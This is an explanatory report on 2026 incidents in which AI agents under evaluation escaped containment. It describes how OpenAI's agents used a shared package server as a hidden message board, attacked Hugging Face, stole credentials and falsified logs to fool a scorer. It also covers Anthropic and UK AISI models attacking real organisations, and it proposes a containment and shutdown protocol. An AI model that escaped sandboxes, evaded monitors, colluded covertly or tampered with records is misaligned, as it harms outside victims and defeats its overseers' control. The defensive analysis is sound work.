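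OpenAI is not known to have done anything to stop the agents. Many of them stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day and announced the break-in on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

### Failures of isolation

On 9 July, two agents separately took control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. One then tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The agent got out through the package server instead.

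The barrier between agents was weaker still. OpenAI meant the runs to be separate, but Wijk and colleagues understand that the package server was not designed to hide one user's activity from others. An agent that could install packages could therefore leave a note for others to find. The agents used the server as a message board without having to break into anything.

OpenAI's repair in early July shows why Babcock's group asked for a secure reset. The clean server contained none of the old messages, but engineers had not reset the research model. Part of its training had taken place while agents were using the first message board and getting online. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded this kind of improvised cooperation, which probably made the agents more likely to try it again. The new server had been running for less than 47 hours when an agent used it to reach a public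 website, and a new message board appeared the same day.

Isolation between tests failed again on 19 July. Agents running on a different internal model found a key that earlier agents had left in readable storage and used it to regain administrator access to the package server.

### Failures of monitoring

Three alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, led OpenAI's staff to investigate before they made the link. Each was about a disturbance inside OpenAI's network, and none reported that agents were on the internet or attacking another company.

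The third alert came nearly eight days after an agent first ran a command on a Hugging Face server. It was about an attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that attack played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have learned of its role in the break-in only when Hugging Face traced the break-in back to it.

The response on 19 July was much faster than the detection, but still too slow to prevent harm after the alert. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By 15:59, they controlled the machine that ran their container. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. The delay put monitoring at risk as well as containment, because an agent with the monitoring tool's credentials may be able to interfere with the next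 alert.

The classifiers against hacking had to be off for the test, but the evaluation also lacked other safeguards that OpenAI uses elsewhere. Its commercial products have standing instructions for the model to stay within bounds and an automatic reviewer that checks risky commands before they run. The monitoring of written reasoning that OpenAI used for its internal coding agents did not cover these runs either. Leaving out the reviewer was harder to justify than switching off the classifiers, because a reviewer that stopped only actions against outside systems would still have let the agents attack their assigned targets. OpenAI's later trials on records of the incident suggest that its existing reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

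### Failures of escalation

By 27 June, OpenAI's staff had most of the information they needed. An internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The staff who responded to the June alert worked out that agents were using the package server as a message board and to get into other parts of the network.

OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. They fixed a compromised server, which was a familiar kind of problem, and let the evaluations restart. If they had known that agents were sharing discoveries, they would have had reason to ask whether closing one route was enough.

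These signals look clearer in hindsight than they were, because no one had seen a large group of agents carry out an attack like this before. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signs, and has since begun writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a run.

Stopping the run on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, might not have prevented it. OpenAI did stop the evaluations in early July, but the agents were back on the internet within hours of the restart. A pause helps only if someone uses it to find out what the agents were doing and why.

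### What the agents were trying to do

Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks that could not be solved in the permitted way. According to OpenAI, no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 make up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The longer an agent worked without success, the more likely it was to explore its surroundings and find the board.

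The two reports differ about the motive. OpenAI describes agents that wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the secret for any task, but they believed that the scorer would read their records and reject an answer obtained by a forbidden method. They attacked another company partly to get around this check. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting what they already had.

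When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them took part. The participants' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the results to be useful and were inclined to help other agents.

The reports also differ on whether the records are reliable. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts OpenAI gave them. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

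The investigators list other limits on their work. They spent six working days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators state that they disclosed any removal important to their conclusions. They did not examine the safeguards, OpenAI's response, the earlier events in training or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and they could not run the main model. They accepted no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI.

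The transcripts were also too long for people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. Instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes in its analysis that went unnoticed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Their counts of messages and agents are therefore more reliable than their explanation of why the agents acted as they did.

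### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

On 30 July, Anthropic reported that it had searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which its models might have reached the internet, and had found three incidents across six runs. In August it discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. The total is now four incidents in seven runs.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. It would have missed harmful behaviour that left no trace of internet access. Like the OpenAI investigation, it also relied on a model to judge the behaviour of related models.

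In these cases, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, so no agent had to break out of anything. One outside partner had built all the evaluations, and the models ran without the filters against hacking that protect Anthropic's released products.

What the models did with the connection varied:

| Model | What happened |
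|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target; it copied user data and deleted records |
| An internal research model | It broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real |
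| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task |

The Opus 4.6 incident took place in January 2026 and came to light in August. No monitor or person noticed it during the run, whereas at OpenAI there was an alarm that people misjudged. The incident went unnoticed although the runs in the four incidents involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

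### The UK institute's incident, and a report about Meta

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that its evaluators ran 122 times with seven models. They had deliberately allowed internet access to measure what the models could do with the resources a human attacker would have. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations.

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. The project's maintainer refused. The institute has found no resulting harm, but it concedes that several cases came close to causing harm and that human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, prevented it.

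The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. A general security monitor then flagged unusual data leaving the network, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Escalation worked well, and the sandbox kept the agents out of the institute's other systems, though none tried to break in. The failures were allowing open internet access and not having a monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. The institute had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

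Some accounts, including OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), name Meta alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. The OECD account is an entry in a database of AI incidents. Its summary is labelled as AI-generated and does not separate what Meta's models did from what the others did. It has too little detail to establish when a Meta incident happened or which safeguard failed, so the comparison here leaves Meta out and covers three organisations.

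| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How agents reached the internet | Through flaws in a supporting service | Through a connection left open by mistake | Through access granted on purpose |
| How the organisation found out | An alert about a different attack | A search of old records | An alert about outgoing data |
| Longest delay before discovery | Nearly eight days after the first command on Hugging Face's servers | About seven months | About three days |
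| Were filters against hacking on? | No | No | No |

### Was the environment at fault?

A misconfigured environment is a good explanation of how the agents in Anthropic's four incidents got access. The company believes none of the incidents would have happened if the evaluations had been cut off from the internet as intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* goes further and treats them as one problem with a supplier instead of four separate failures by models.

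That explains why the connection was open but not what the models did with it. The UK institute's agents all had internet access, yet the results differed greatly between models. Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, while the other five models did so in none of their 44. The samples are small, and weaker models may have been unable to do as much.

The environment can also affect behaviour by making a task seem impossible. Many of OpenAI's agents had unsolvable tasks, and faulty instructions in some of the UK institute's runs led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. Impossible tasks probably make agents more likely to exceed their permitted limits, but the UK institute also saw agents do so in other runs where they had everything they needed.

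A related explanation is that sandboxes are inherently too weak to hold capable agents. Only the OpenAI case tests this, since Anthropic's connection was open and the UK agents were allowed to go online. OpenAI's agents defeated the virtual machine around a sandbox and found a new flaw in the package server soon after engineers had closed the old one. This is strong evidence against relying on any single barrier, but weaker evidence against sandboxes in general, because the agents escaped mainly through a complicated service that thousands of them shared. A test environment without such a service would have been harder to escape.

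### Were the models misaligned?

A model is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its developers intended. In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment. Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, so the company concluded that Claude had attacked real systems by mistake.

Anthropic has since withdrawn that reading. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual results from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the record. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been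 during the incident. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

The internal research model stopped when it realised its mistake, but this may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most cases when the researchers reran it from points in the record. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that it was allowed to attack. When the researchers added clues that it had no authorisation, it went ahead much less often. That looks more like carelessness about permission than determination to continue regardless.

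OpenAI's review of its training records found that cheating and unauthorised probing became more common over the training runs that produced the research model, and that some of this behaviour earned rewards. In one case, an agent copied the program it was supposed to recreate and received a good score. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* classifies the incident as goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal in training that leads it to do unwanted things elsewhere. This classification blurs the line between misalignment and a faulty environment, since a model can acquire such a goal from broken tasks and loopholes in training.

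There is good evidence that the agents were misaligned, but only in a narrow sense, in that they broke rules to complete their assigned tasks or to appear to have completed them. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its own incidents, and no attempts to hide evidence. OpenAI's agents did try to hide evidence, but both reports describe this as aimed at the automatic scorer, with little or no sign that the agents tried to deceive people.

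### Did the models simply become too capable?

Greater capability made the OpenAI incident possible. The agents found unreported flaws and combined them with stolen credentials faster than OpenAI's staff could follow. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect that better security controls alone will not be enough as agents improve.

More capable models can do more with a given opening, but training affects how often they try to exploit it. In an artificial version of the Mythos 5 scenario, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that changes in training explain the improvement. An early version of Opus 4.6 had already broken into real systems in January, so the problem did not begin with the summer's models.

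The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, combines these explanations. Its September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, treats the OpenAI case as a warning of one way people could lose control of AI. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three conditions that must all be present: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it.

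Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treats a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery about models. The dates partly support them, since OpenAI's staff had warnings in May, June and early July and could have acted on them without any advance in AI research. But the panel also says the immediate lesson is that basic security was neglected, so the two sides differ mainly over which problem is more serious. Better oversight could have prevented this incident without changing what the model had learned to do when a task looked impossible, and that behavior could cause another incident if a security gap goes unnoticed.

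If all three conditions are necessary, removing any one of them prevents the harm. The environment is the one a security team controls most directly. Anthropic's models would have had no outside target if someone had checked the connection before the run. Securing the environment was harder at OpenAI because the agents needed packages and the flaws in the server were unknown.

### Why the cases give no failure rate

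BTW Media warns against dividing Anthropic's six affected runs by the 141,006 it searched, because the larger number describes the scope of a review. The runs used different models, tests and settings, and they did not all give the agent the same opportunity to do harm. The division gives a rate of about one in 23,500. Anthropic's later figures, seven runs among 481 million transcripts, give about one in 69 million, which is almost 3,000 times lower even though the company had found an additional incident.

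The UK institute's figure is ten runs in 122, or about 8%, which is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's first figure. The gap doesn't measure how careful each organisation was, because the institute's evaluators gave every agent internet access and a difficult hacking task, whereas most of the runs in Anthropic's search probably never had an open connection. The 8% also applies only to this exercise and its mixture of models. With only Mythos 5, it would have been 21%.

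By OpenAI's numbers, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, but this was closer to one event with 700 participants than to 700 independent failures. The agents shared credentials and instructions, and many joined because others had already made progress. Four of Anthropic's seven runs also involved attacks on the same company in the same evaluation, so they weren't fully independent either.

The count of incidents is also incomplete. Anthropic's first search missed one, and OpenAI learned of its largest through an unrelated alert. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board, which the public heard about only months later. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. A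 company that searches its records thoroughly and publishes the results will look worse than one that does neither.

The cases are much better evidence about mechanisms. A single well-documented incident can prove that agents can use a package server to communicate, or that staff can explain away a correct alarm. Some conditions also recurred in organisations with different models and software. In all three, the filters against hacking were off, agents worked for hours or days on difficult tasks, and no monitor stopped them before they acted against outsiders.

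To estimate a failure rate, a team would have to define one kind of run, count an agent's opportunities to do harm, and detect nearly every case in which it did. Anthropic's artificial version of the Mythos 5 scenario comes closest, but its 80% and 30% figures apply to a situation built to provoke the behaviour. Before every harmful action, the models also wrote, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real systems.

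## What does a detailed protocol specify?

A team can use the incidents of 2026 to write rules against the failures they exposed, but not to calculate a failure rate. If someone left a connection open, the protocol needs to specify who checks connections and when. If staff explained away a correct alarm, it needs to specify what they must establish before a run may continue.

### A protocol for the bug-repairing agent

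The table sets out a protocol for the coding agent that repairs bugs. In this example, the agent makes 200 repairs a day in a 10-gigabyte private repository, and each repair takes about 50 commands. Values marked † are illustrative, and a real team would choose its own based on its workload and tests.

| Clause | Rule | Enforcer | Test | Response to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Repair reported bugs in one repository, except in login and payment code | The program that assigns tasks | Submit a task outside the scope | Reject such tasks by hand until the program works |
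| Assumed threats | Planted instructions, harmful packages, careless or malicious staff, an agent that exceeds its task | The security lead | Stage an attack of each kind every three months† | Suspend the affected work until someone closes the gap |
| Permissions | Read the code, write to one branch, run commands in a virtual machine; a person merges | The repository server and the hypervisor | Try to write to the main branch | Withdraw write access |
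| Network destinations | The package server and the repository; at most 1 megabyte† sent out per run, apart from the repair | A firewall at the sandbox and a separate one around the wider network | Try a forbidden address at each firewall | Stop all runs |
| Credentials | A new one for each run, valid for two hours†; no company secrets in the sandbox | The service that issues credentials | Try to use an expired credential | Revoke every credential the agents hold |
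| Shared services | The package server has no internet connection and stores nothing from agents | The server's settings and the outer firewall | Have one run leave a file and another look for it | Take the server offline and rebuild it |
| Logs | Record commands, connections and credential use outside the sandbox | A log service that accepts new entries but no changes | Try to alter an entry; plant events and count them | Pause runs after five minutes† without logs |
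| Monitors | An AI checker before commands with effects outside the working folder; a separate network monitor | The program that passes commands to the sandbox | Plant harmful commands and traffic | Hold commands until the monitor works |
| Alarm thresholds | Three refusals in a row† pause a run; a tripwire or a successful forbidden connection pages the on-call engineer | The alert system | Set off each alarm once a week† | Have a person watch the logs until the alarm works |
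| Stop conditions | A successful forbidden connection; loss of a monitor; a severe alarm that nobody has shown to be false after 30 minutes† | The shutdown controller, a program outside the sandbox | Stop a live run without warning every month† | Disconnect the machines by hand |
| Responsible people | The on-call engineer may stop any run; the security lead and the repository's owner must both approve a restart | The control panel's access rules | Page the engineer at night | Page a deputy after five minutes†; stop automatically after 15† |
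| Reset | Delete the virtual machine after each run and build the next from a saved image | The hypervisor | Leave a marker and look for it after the reset | Retire the image and rebuild from the original software |
| Rules for changes | Two people approve each change; exceptions expire after seven days†; a new model counts as a change | The system that stores the settings | Submit a change with one approval | Restore the last approved settings |

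Some of these clauses make up for the weaknesses of others. With a limit of 1 megabyte per run, copying the whole repository out would take 10,000 runs, or 50 days at 200 runs a day. That gives the network monitor and the people who read its alerts plenty of time to notice. But a password would fit in the first request, so the credentials clause keeps company secrets out of the sandbox.

The protocol has a separate clause for the package server because the agents at OpenAI used such a server to exchange messages and to escape containment. Staff fetch new packages on another machine, check them, and then copy them to the server. An agent that took over the server would still have no internet connection.

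A forbidden connection that succeeds triggers a page to an engineer, because it means that both firewalls have failed. A blocked attempt does not trigger a page, because some ordinary packages try to contact outside sites when they install, and an engineer who was paged for every attempt would soon stop reading the pages.

The protocol has a clause on changes because it can become unsafe even if its text stays the same. At the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, open internet access became riskier as models improved. If a new model counts as a change, someone has to review the old permissions. The expiry date forces a similar review of exceptions, which otherwise tend to stay in place after the person who asked for them has forgotten why.

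### Why each clause needs an enforcer, a test and a response

A rule that nothing enforces works only if the agent chooses to follow it. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but nothing blocked that access.

It is still worth asking agents to stay within their task. After the July incident, OpenAI wrote a new evaluation to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its usual level when the model had the standing instructions and supporting software of Codex, a commercial product. That is a large reduction for a simple measure, but in an evaluation with thousands of agents, a few may still attack. A protocol therefore has to name an enforcer that the agent cannot overrule, such as a firewall or a specific person. "The security team" is too vague,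 because each member can assume that a colleague has dealt with the problem.

A detailed protocol includes tests because a control can be specified correctly but missing from the running system. Each test has to reach the control it is meant to check. If the sandbox's firewall blocks a test connection, the connection never reaches the outer firewall, so testing the outer one requires a second connection sent from a point between the two. An empty log is also ambiguous, since it could mean that nothing happened or that recording had stopped. Testers can find out whether recording works by planting a known event and checking that it appears in the log.

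A team should decide in advance how to respond when a control fails, because by then people usually have a reason to carry on. A run may have taken days and used a lot of computing time, and the failure may look harmless. The protocol also has to set defaults, such as whether commands go through unchecked or wait when the AI checker crashes. Waiting is safer, but work then stops whenever the checker fails, and a team that hasn't planned for that will be tempted to switch the checker off.

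### OpenAI's plan of August 2026

OpenAI's technical report on the July incident ends with a plan that covers many of the same clauses. OpenAI lists its security and monitoring measures under "Changes made", although some were unfinished. The table separates finished measures from unfinished ones based on the wording of each item.

| Area | In place | Under way or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Two separate layers of isolation for high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one around the wider group of machines | Narrower outbound access across all research machines |
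| Shared services | High-risk work may use only a cached internet service, and only where a task needs it | Isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that sandboxes can reach |
| Monitoring | Monitors read the written reasoning of frontier models in training and evaluation, and of internal coding agents | Extending this to every model that has tools; more sensors and tripwires |
| Alarms | The most severe alerts page staff at any hour | A goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light |
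| Stopping | Staff may end a run, and should pause it if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | Automatic termination if nobody answers; a company-wide tool for halting evaluations |
| Decisions | A general response plan for AI safety incidents | Severity levels, and named people to decide on pausing, isolating and restoring |

The two network layers address the weakness the agents exploited in July, when one compromised service was enough to reach the internet. OpenAI has added controls to prevent a compromised service from changing its own network limits. Without those controls, the two layers could fail together. But work on shared services, which provided the main route out, was still under way in August.

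If a notification takes 30 minutes and the decision another 30, an agent can work for an hour before anyone begins to stop it. That is still much less than the five and a half hours of 19 July. Under the new rule, responders should have paused the activity more than two hours before agents were reading OpenAI's stored secrets.

It is less clear what the rule would have changed on 27 June. The staff on call knew the alarm was real, but they thought the activity was acceptable. The new rule would have required a pause only if the alert had counted as one of the most severe, and OpenAI was still developing the severity levels that would decide this.

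### The UK institute's changes and the design of tasks

On 1 October 2026, UK AISI published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained. The changes concern internet access, live monitoring and evaluation design, all of which had been weaknesses in its July exercise. The design was weak because faulty instructions made some tasks seem impossible.

Evaluation design belongs in a security protocol because a strict rule can make a task impossible, and an agent may respond by attacking the rule. On 8 May, two months before the break-in, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it couldn't fetch them without internet access. After reasoning for a long time, it tried to compromise the package server, one of the few tools it could reach. The attempt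 failed, but the agent left a file on the server. Within a week, other agents were exchanging notes on the server.

A protocol can reduce this pressure by requiring someone to check that a task is solvable within the permitted limits, and by giving the agent an acceptable way to stop. The bug-repairing agent will sometimes get a report about a fault that appears only when the program connects to an outside service. It can't reproduce that fault in its sandbox, so it should be able to return the report with an explanation. If the company judges the agent only by the number of bugs it closes, it rewards the agent for finding a way around the limits.

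### Stopping what the agent has started

A stop condition is an event, fixed in advance, that requires halting the run. Halting the agent alone may not be enough, because it may already have handed work to another agent, scheduled a job for later or started a program that runs without it. Lu proposes coordinated shutdown, which stops all of this activity together.

The evaluation environment keeps a record of everything each agent starts or delegates, including scheduled tasks and the permissions they use. Agents must not be able to change this record. When a stop condition occurs, a shutdown controller uses the record to find the related work, cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules and revokes access.

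The order of shutdown steps can matter. In Lu's example, a program expects a regular signal from the agent and starts a new task if the signal stops, so the controller must disable the program before halting the agent. If the program runs in the same virtual machine as the agent's other work, freezing the whole machine stops everything at once. The problem is harder when the program runs elsewhere, such as on a shared test server.

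Saved instructions, shared memory and altered settings can also affect later runs. At 16:48 on 19 July, one of OpenAI's agents created an administrator account on the package server. Responders began stopping the runs 49 minutes later but did not delete the account until 00:55 the next day. For more than seven hours after the shutdown began, any other agent that had learned the password might have been able to use the account.

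A coordinated shutdown relies on a complete record of what the agent has started. This record has to come from the systems that start the work, because an agent's own list could leave something out. Even this record will miss a program that the agent starts in an unknown way. Disposable machines help because deleting a machine also deletes any programs on it that nobody knew about. Lu also points out that shutdown cannot necessarily undo an effect on the outside world. If the agent has already sent a file to another organisation, shutdown can only stop it from sending more.

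### American and Australian guidance

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber security agency (CISA). It refers to AI as "super intelligence" (SI), the US government's preferred term. In November, the Australian Signals Directorate followed with *Securing AI testing environments*. Both deal mainly with testing, but they differ in scope.

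| | United States, October 2026 | Australia, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity covered | Training and evaluating very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision | Testing hacking skills, or testing AI for use in cyber defence |
| Ordinary use | May also apply | Excluded |
| Main readers | Organisations that train or evaluate such agents | Senior leaders who authorise the tests |
| Organisation | Ten practices, from preparing for an incident to reporting it in public | The design and operation of a secure test environment |
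| Access | A strict list of permitted destinations where possible, behind a monitored gateway | Limited permissions and short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke |
| Stopping | Ways to block, contain or end an agent's activity rapidly | Emergency shutdown procedures that staff have tested |

The American and Australian recommendations mostly reinforce each other. The American agencies advise giving agents clear instructions about a task's scope and limits, while the Australian guidance warns against relying only on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards. Following both means writing the limits into the instructions and also enforcing them from outside the model.

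The American guidance is more specific about agents that work together or try to persist. It recommends using single-use machines where possible, limiting communication between agents to intended channels, and giving particular attention to any way an agent could copy a model or run one without monitoring. It also tells organisations to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

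The guidance defines a "control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed and that breaks the operator's policies or controls, whether or not it affects an outsider. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. In its announcement, NSA (2026) describes control incidents more narrowly, as actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. An agent that broke out of its sandbox but reached nothing beyond it would count under the guidance, but perhaps not under the announcement's description. A team should use the broader definition, because an escape without consequences can alert it to a weakness before that weakness causes harm.

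The guidance excludes actions caused by prompt injection because an attacker instructed them. That distinction helps researchers who want to know whether a model misbehaves by itself, but it distracts an engineer on call. If the bug-repairing agent starts sending code to a stranger, the engineer has to stop it before finding out whether it was acting by itself or following a comment in a bug report. The protocol's stop conditions therefore do not refer to the cause.

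*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the guidance also warns against relying solely on AI systems to monitor and restrain other AI systems. This advice is hard to follow. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI for this work because of the amount of data involved. The bug-repairing agent alone issues 10,000 commands a day. Fixed rules are a partial solution, since a firewall can check every connection without relying on an AI system or a person.

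The agencies also want executives who have been briefed on the risks to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. This makes sense for restarts, because an executive can weigh a delay against the danger and is less likely to be the person whose experiment is on hold. But a pause often can't wait for an executive. The protocol in the table lets one engineer stop a run but requires two people to restart it, much as Guillotine makes it easier to tighten restrictions than to loosen them.

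Neither set of guidance can settle who is responsible when one company builds the model and another uses it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 400 people in May, lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as future work. A company that buys its coding agent should therefore include the supplier's emergency contact and each side's duties in its protocol. The company may be able to stop the agent on its own, but only the supplier can investigate the model.

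### When the law requires a report

The American guidance recommends that companies notify the government of incidents, but two state laws can require them to. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the main duties under the New York law.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
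|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million | $1 million for a first violation |

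Both laws apply to a "critical safety incident", and California sets a high threshold for one. Its definition has four parts:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), if it results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law reserves for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage
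- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke such deception

The break-in at Hugging Face caused no known deaths or injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the part about deception could apply. OpenAI's agents falsified some records, but according to both published investigations, the falsification was aimed at the automatic scorer. Lawyers could dispute whether that scorer was one of the developer's controls and how much the incident raised the risk of a catastrophe. But the incident clearly meets the federal agencies' voluntary definition of a control incident.

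California's reporting deadline starts when an incident is discovered, so it doesn't limit how long an incident can go unnoticed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find out until August, so even a 24-hour deadline would not have produced a report before then. Reporting an incident soon after it happens depends on how quickly the protocol's monitors and logs reveal it.

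A company that only uses a coding agent falls outside both laws because it has not trained a frontier model. It may have other duties under privacy law or its contracts, for instance if customer data leaks. Its protocol should still specify who reports an incident to whom, and how soon. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend a channel for reports from outsiders. The victim of an incident may be the first to notice it, as when Hugging Face found the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI knew of any connection.

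### How strict should a protocol be?

A protocol's strictness should depend on what an agent can access and how capable it is. Access is easier to assess, because a team can list the files, credentials and connections it has granted. Capability has to be estimated, and the estimate may be wrong after a new round of training. Lu notes that this uncertainty is greatest for evaluators, who may encounter abilities nobody anticipated while some safeguards are off. For selected high-risk runs, she suggests fuller records, closer review and a lower threshold for flagging anything unusual.

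The table compares three uses of an AI agent. The levels are illustrative.

| | Answers questions about public code | Repairs bugs in private code | Takes a hacking test with filters off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Public websites, without uploads | The package server and the repository | None; staff load all software beforehand |
| Monitoring | A sample of the logs | A checker before risky commands, and a network monitor | Live monitoring of every action |
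| Response to an unexplained alarm | End that run | Pause that run, or all runs if the alarm is severe | Pause every run |
| Who may approve a restart | Any engineer | Two named people | The security lead and an executive |

A rule disrupts little work if few legitimate tasks need what it forbids. Suppose one repair in 20 needs a package that the server doesn't have, and staff take four hours to check a new one. Then ten of the 200 daily repairs arrive late, a modest disruption in return for keeping the server off the internet. Human approval of every command would be a much greater burden. At 20 seconds each, approving 10,000 commands a day would take about 56 hours, the work of seven people. They would probably also do it badly, since Anthropic's paid testers rarely refused a dangerous command once they had seen 50 prompts.

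The disruption from a false alarm depends on how much it stops. Suppose the company gets two severe false alarms a week, and each halts work for an hour. About 17 of the week's 1,400 repairs are late if every agent stops, but only two are late if just the affected run stops. Responders can stop a single run safely only if they know the trouble is confined to it. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns in its incident response framework that failing to grasp the extent of an incident can lead to excessive suspension of whole systems. Good logs and separate credentials therefore make a strict protocol less disruptive to follow, as well as safer.

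Waiting for approval to restart agents can cause more disruption than the initial pause. If only an executive who works office hours can approve a restart, a false alarm at 6 p.m. on Friday stops the agents for 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. After one or two weekends like that, the on-call engineer will hesitate to pause them. It is much better to give a deputy authority to restart the agents at weekends than to have an alarm that people are reluctant to act on.

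Strict containment also makes a test less informative. Human attackers can use the internet, so a model tested without it may seem less dangerous than it is. Lu's simulated outside system keeps some of the realism, but somebody has to build it, and a capable agent may notice that it isn't real.

OpenAI says its controls before July balanced security and usefulness according to its understanding of the threat at the time, and that the rules varied because some work needed web browsing or packages. It misjudged the threat, and every decision about strictness depends on the same kind of estimate. It is safer to start with tight limits and loosen them as evidence comes in, because complaints and late repairs quickly reveal a limit that is too tight, while one that is too loose may go unnoticed until there is an incident.

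## How is a protocol tested before it is used?

Nobody complains about a limit that is too loose, so a team has to look for one deliberately, ideally before the agent starts work. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to test their controls before relying on them, by having both people and AI systems attack them. Security specialists call these authorised attackers a red team. Simpler checks should come first, so that skilled attackers don't spend their time finding basic mistakes, such as a connection left open.

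### A test sequence for the bug-repairing agent

The team can test the protocol for the bug-repairing agent in five stages, using a copy of the system that contains invented code and passwords that give access to nothing. The company owns all the "outside" servers in the copy, so the tests would do no harm even if every barrier failed. Values marked † are illustrative.

| Stage | What the team does | Pass criterion |
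|---|---|---|
| 1. Configuration | Compares the running system with the written protocol | No differences, apart from approved exceptions that have not expired |
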